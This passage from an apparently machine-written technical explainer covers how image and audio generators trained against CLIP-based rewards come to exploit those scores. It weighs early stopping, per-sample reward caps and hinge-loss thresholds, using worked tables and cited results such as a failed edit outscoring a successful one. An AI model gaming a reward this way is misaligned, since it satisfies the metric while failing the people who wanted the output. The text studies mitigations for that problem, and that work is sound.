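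### Limits of early stopping

Stopping halts the decline but doesn't remove its cause. The score still overrates the same outputs, and anyone who resumes training with it will continue where the first run left off. The saved version may also have learned some exploits already. In the worked example, the average match was still rising at step 200, but the average can hide a group of prompts that had started to get worse. Suppose half of the prompts name one sound event and half name several:

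| Training step | Match, one event | Match, several events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

Prompts with one event do best at step 400 and prompts with several do best at step 100, so step 200 is a compromise between the two. AutoSynth's results suggest such differences occur in practice, because the same training improved the match for sound-design prompts and worsened it for descriptions of real recordings. A developer could keep two versions and choose between them by prompt type, but in this example that would raise the average match only from 0.69 to about 0.71.

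McAllister and colleagues found that grid-like patterns appeared in Flow-GRPO's images late in training, faded, and then returned. The patterns were severe at epoch 830, at least in the hand-picked examples shown. The researchers think the combined reward penalized the grids only weakly, so noisy updates could make the generator start and stop producing them.

This makes both simple stopping rules risky. A developer who stops at the first decline might be reacting to a problem that more training would have removed. One who trains for a fixed time might keep a version like the one from epoch 830, and a held-out measure that barely responds to grids would not prevent this. Saving many versions and looking at pictures from each would help. The finite-difference method never produced the grids in equally long training with the same reward, so in this case a better training method solved the problem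 more completely than a better stopping point would have.

### Reward caps

Early stopping ends training for all prompts at once. A reward cap works on each sample, by paying nothing extra once the score is high enough. Hao and colleagues used one to keep pictures relevant to the user's original prompt:

relevance reward = min(20s − 5.6, 0)

Here s is the CLIP similarity between the picture and that prompt. This part of the reward is −0.6 at a similarity of 0.25, reaches 0 at 0.28, and stays at 0 for any higher similarity. The rest of the reward was the improvement in an aesthetic score, minus the KL penalty. Once a picture was relevant enough, GPT-2 could therefore increase its reward only by making the picture more attractive.

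They applied the cap to each picture before averaging. Suppose three pictures for a prompt have similarities of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.32. Their average is 0.28, so capping the average would give the maximum reward of 0. Capping each picture separately gives rewards of −1.2, 0 and 0, which average −0.4, so two good pictures can't make up for a bad one.

The final pictures had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.28 for users' original prompts, while the aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26. Since the average stayed below the cap, this experiment provides little evidence of how well the cap prevents exploits of CLIP. The experiment also shifted optimization pressure to the aesthetic score, which had no cap and also uses CLIP's image embedding. Hao and colleagues found that very long rewritten prompts sometimes gave attractive but misleading pictures, and they limited prompt length during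 training.

A cap would also keep GRPO from training on meaningless differences. Four pictures with similarities between 0.30 and 0.32 would all receive the same reward under this cap, so their advantages would be zero and the group would have no effect on the weights.

However, a cap doesn't distinguish a true match from an exploit that reaches the same score. Without the cap, this formula would score the failed sunglasses edit from Zhou and colleagues (0.356) 1.7 points higher than the successful one (0.271). With the cap, the failed edit would still score higher, but only by 0.18 points, earning 0 to the successful edit's −0.18.

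Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, used a similar cap in the form of a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, λ − r)

where r is the reward and λ the threshold. Above λ the loss is 0, so the picture no longer changes the generator. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, a preference score based on CLIP, and compared four thresholds. The other three scores in the table were not part of the reward.

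| Threshold λ | HPSv2.1 (reward) | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.386 | 15.36 | 23.47 | 1.35 |
| 0.55 | 0.409 | 15.77 | 23.71 | 1.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.409 | 15.73 | 23.71 | 1.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.402 | 15.73 | 23.51 | 1.39 |

The average HPSv2.1 score reached 0.386 even with a threshold of 0.35 on each picture's score. The generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on pictures below the threshold also raises the scores of pictures above it.

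Liang and colleagues conclude that too high a threshold makes the optimization too aggressive, but the loss formula casts some doubt on this. Below the threshold λ, the gradient of the loss doesn't depend on λ, so the runs at 0.75 and 0.95 could differ systematically only if some training pictures scored above 0.75, almost twice the average. If none did, the fall in ImageReward from 1.48 to 1.39 was chance variation between runs. The lower scores at 0.35 are more convincing, because the average there was above the threshold and many pictures must have stopped contributing.

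A single threshold also suits some prompts better than others. The famous paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, so a cap of 0.28 would be above the scores of some correct pictures and below those of others. A developer could set a separate cap for each prompt, for example at the similarity score of a real picture that people had confirmed as a match. Large sets of training prompts rarely come with such pictures, and collecting them would make a CLIP reward much less convenient.
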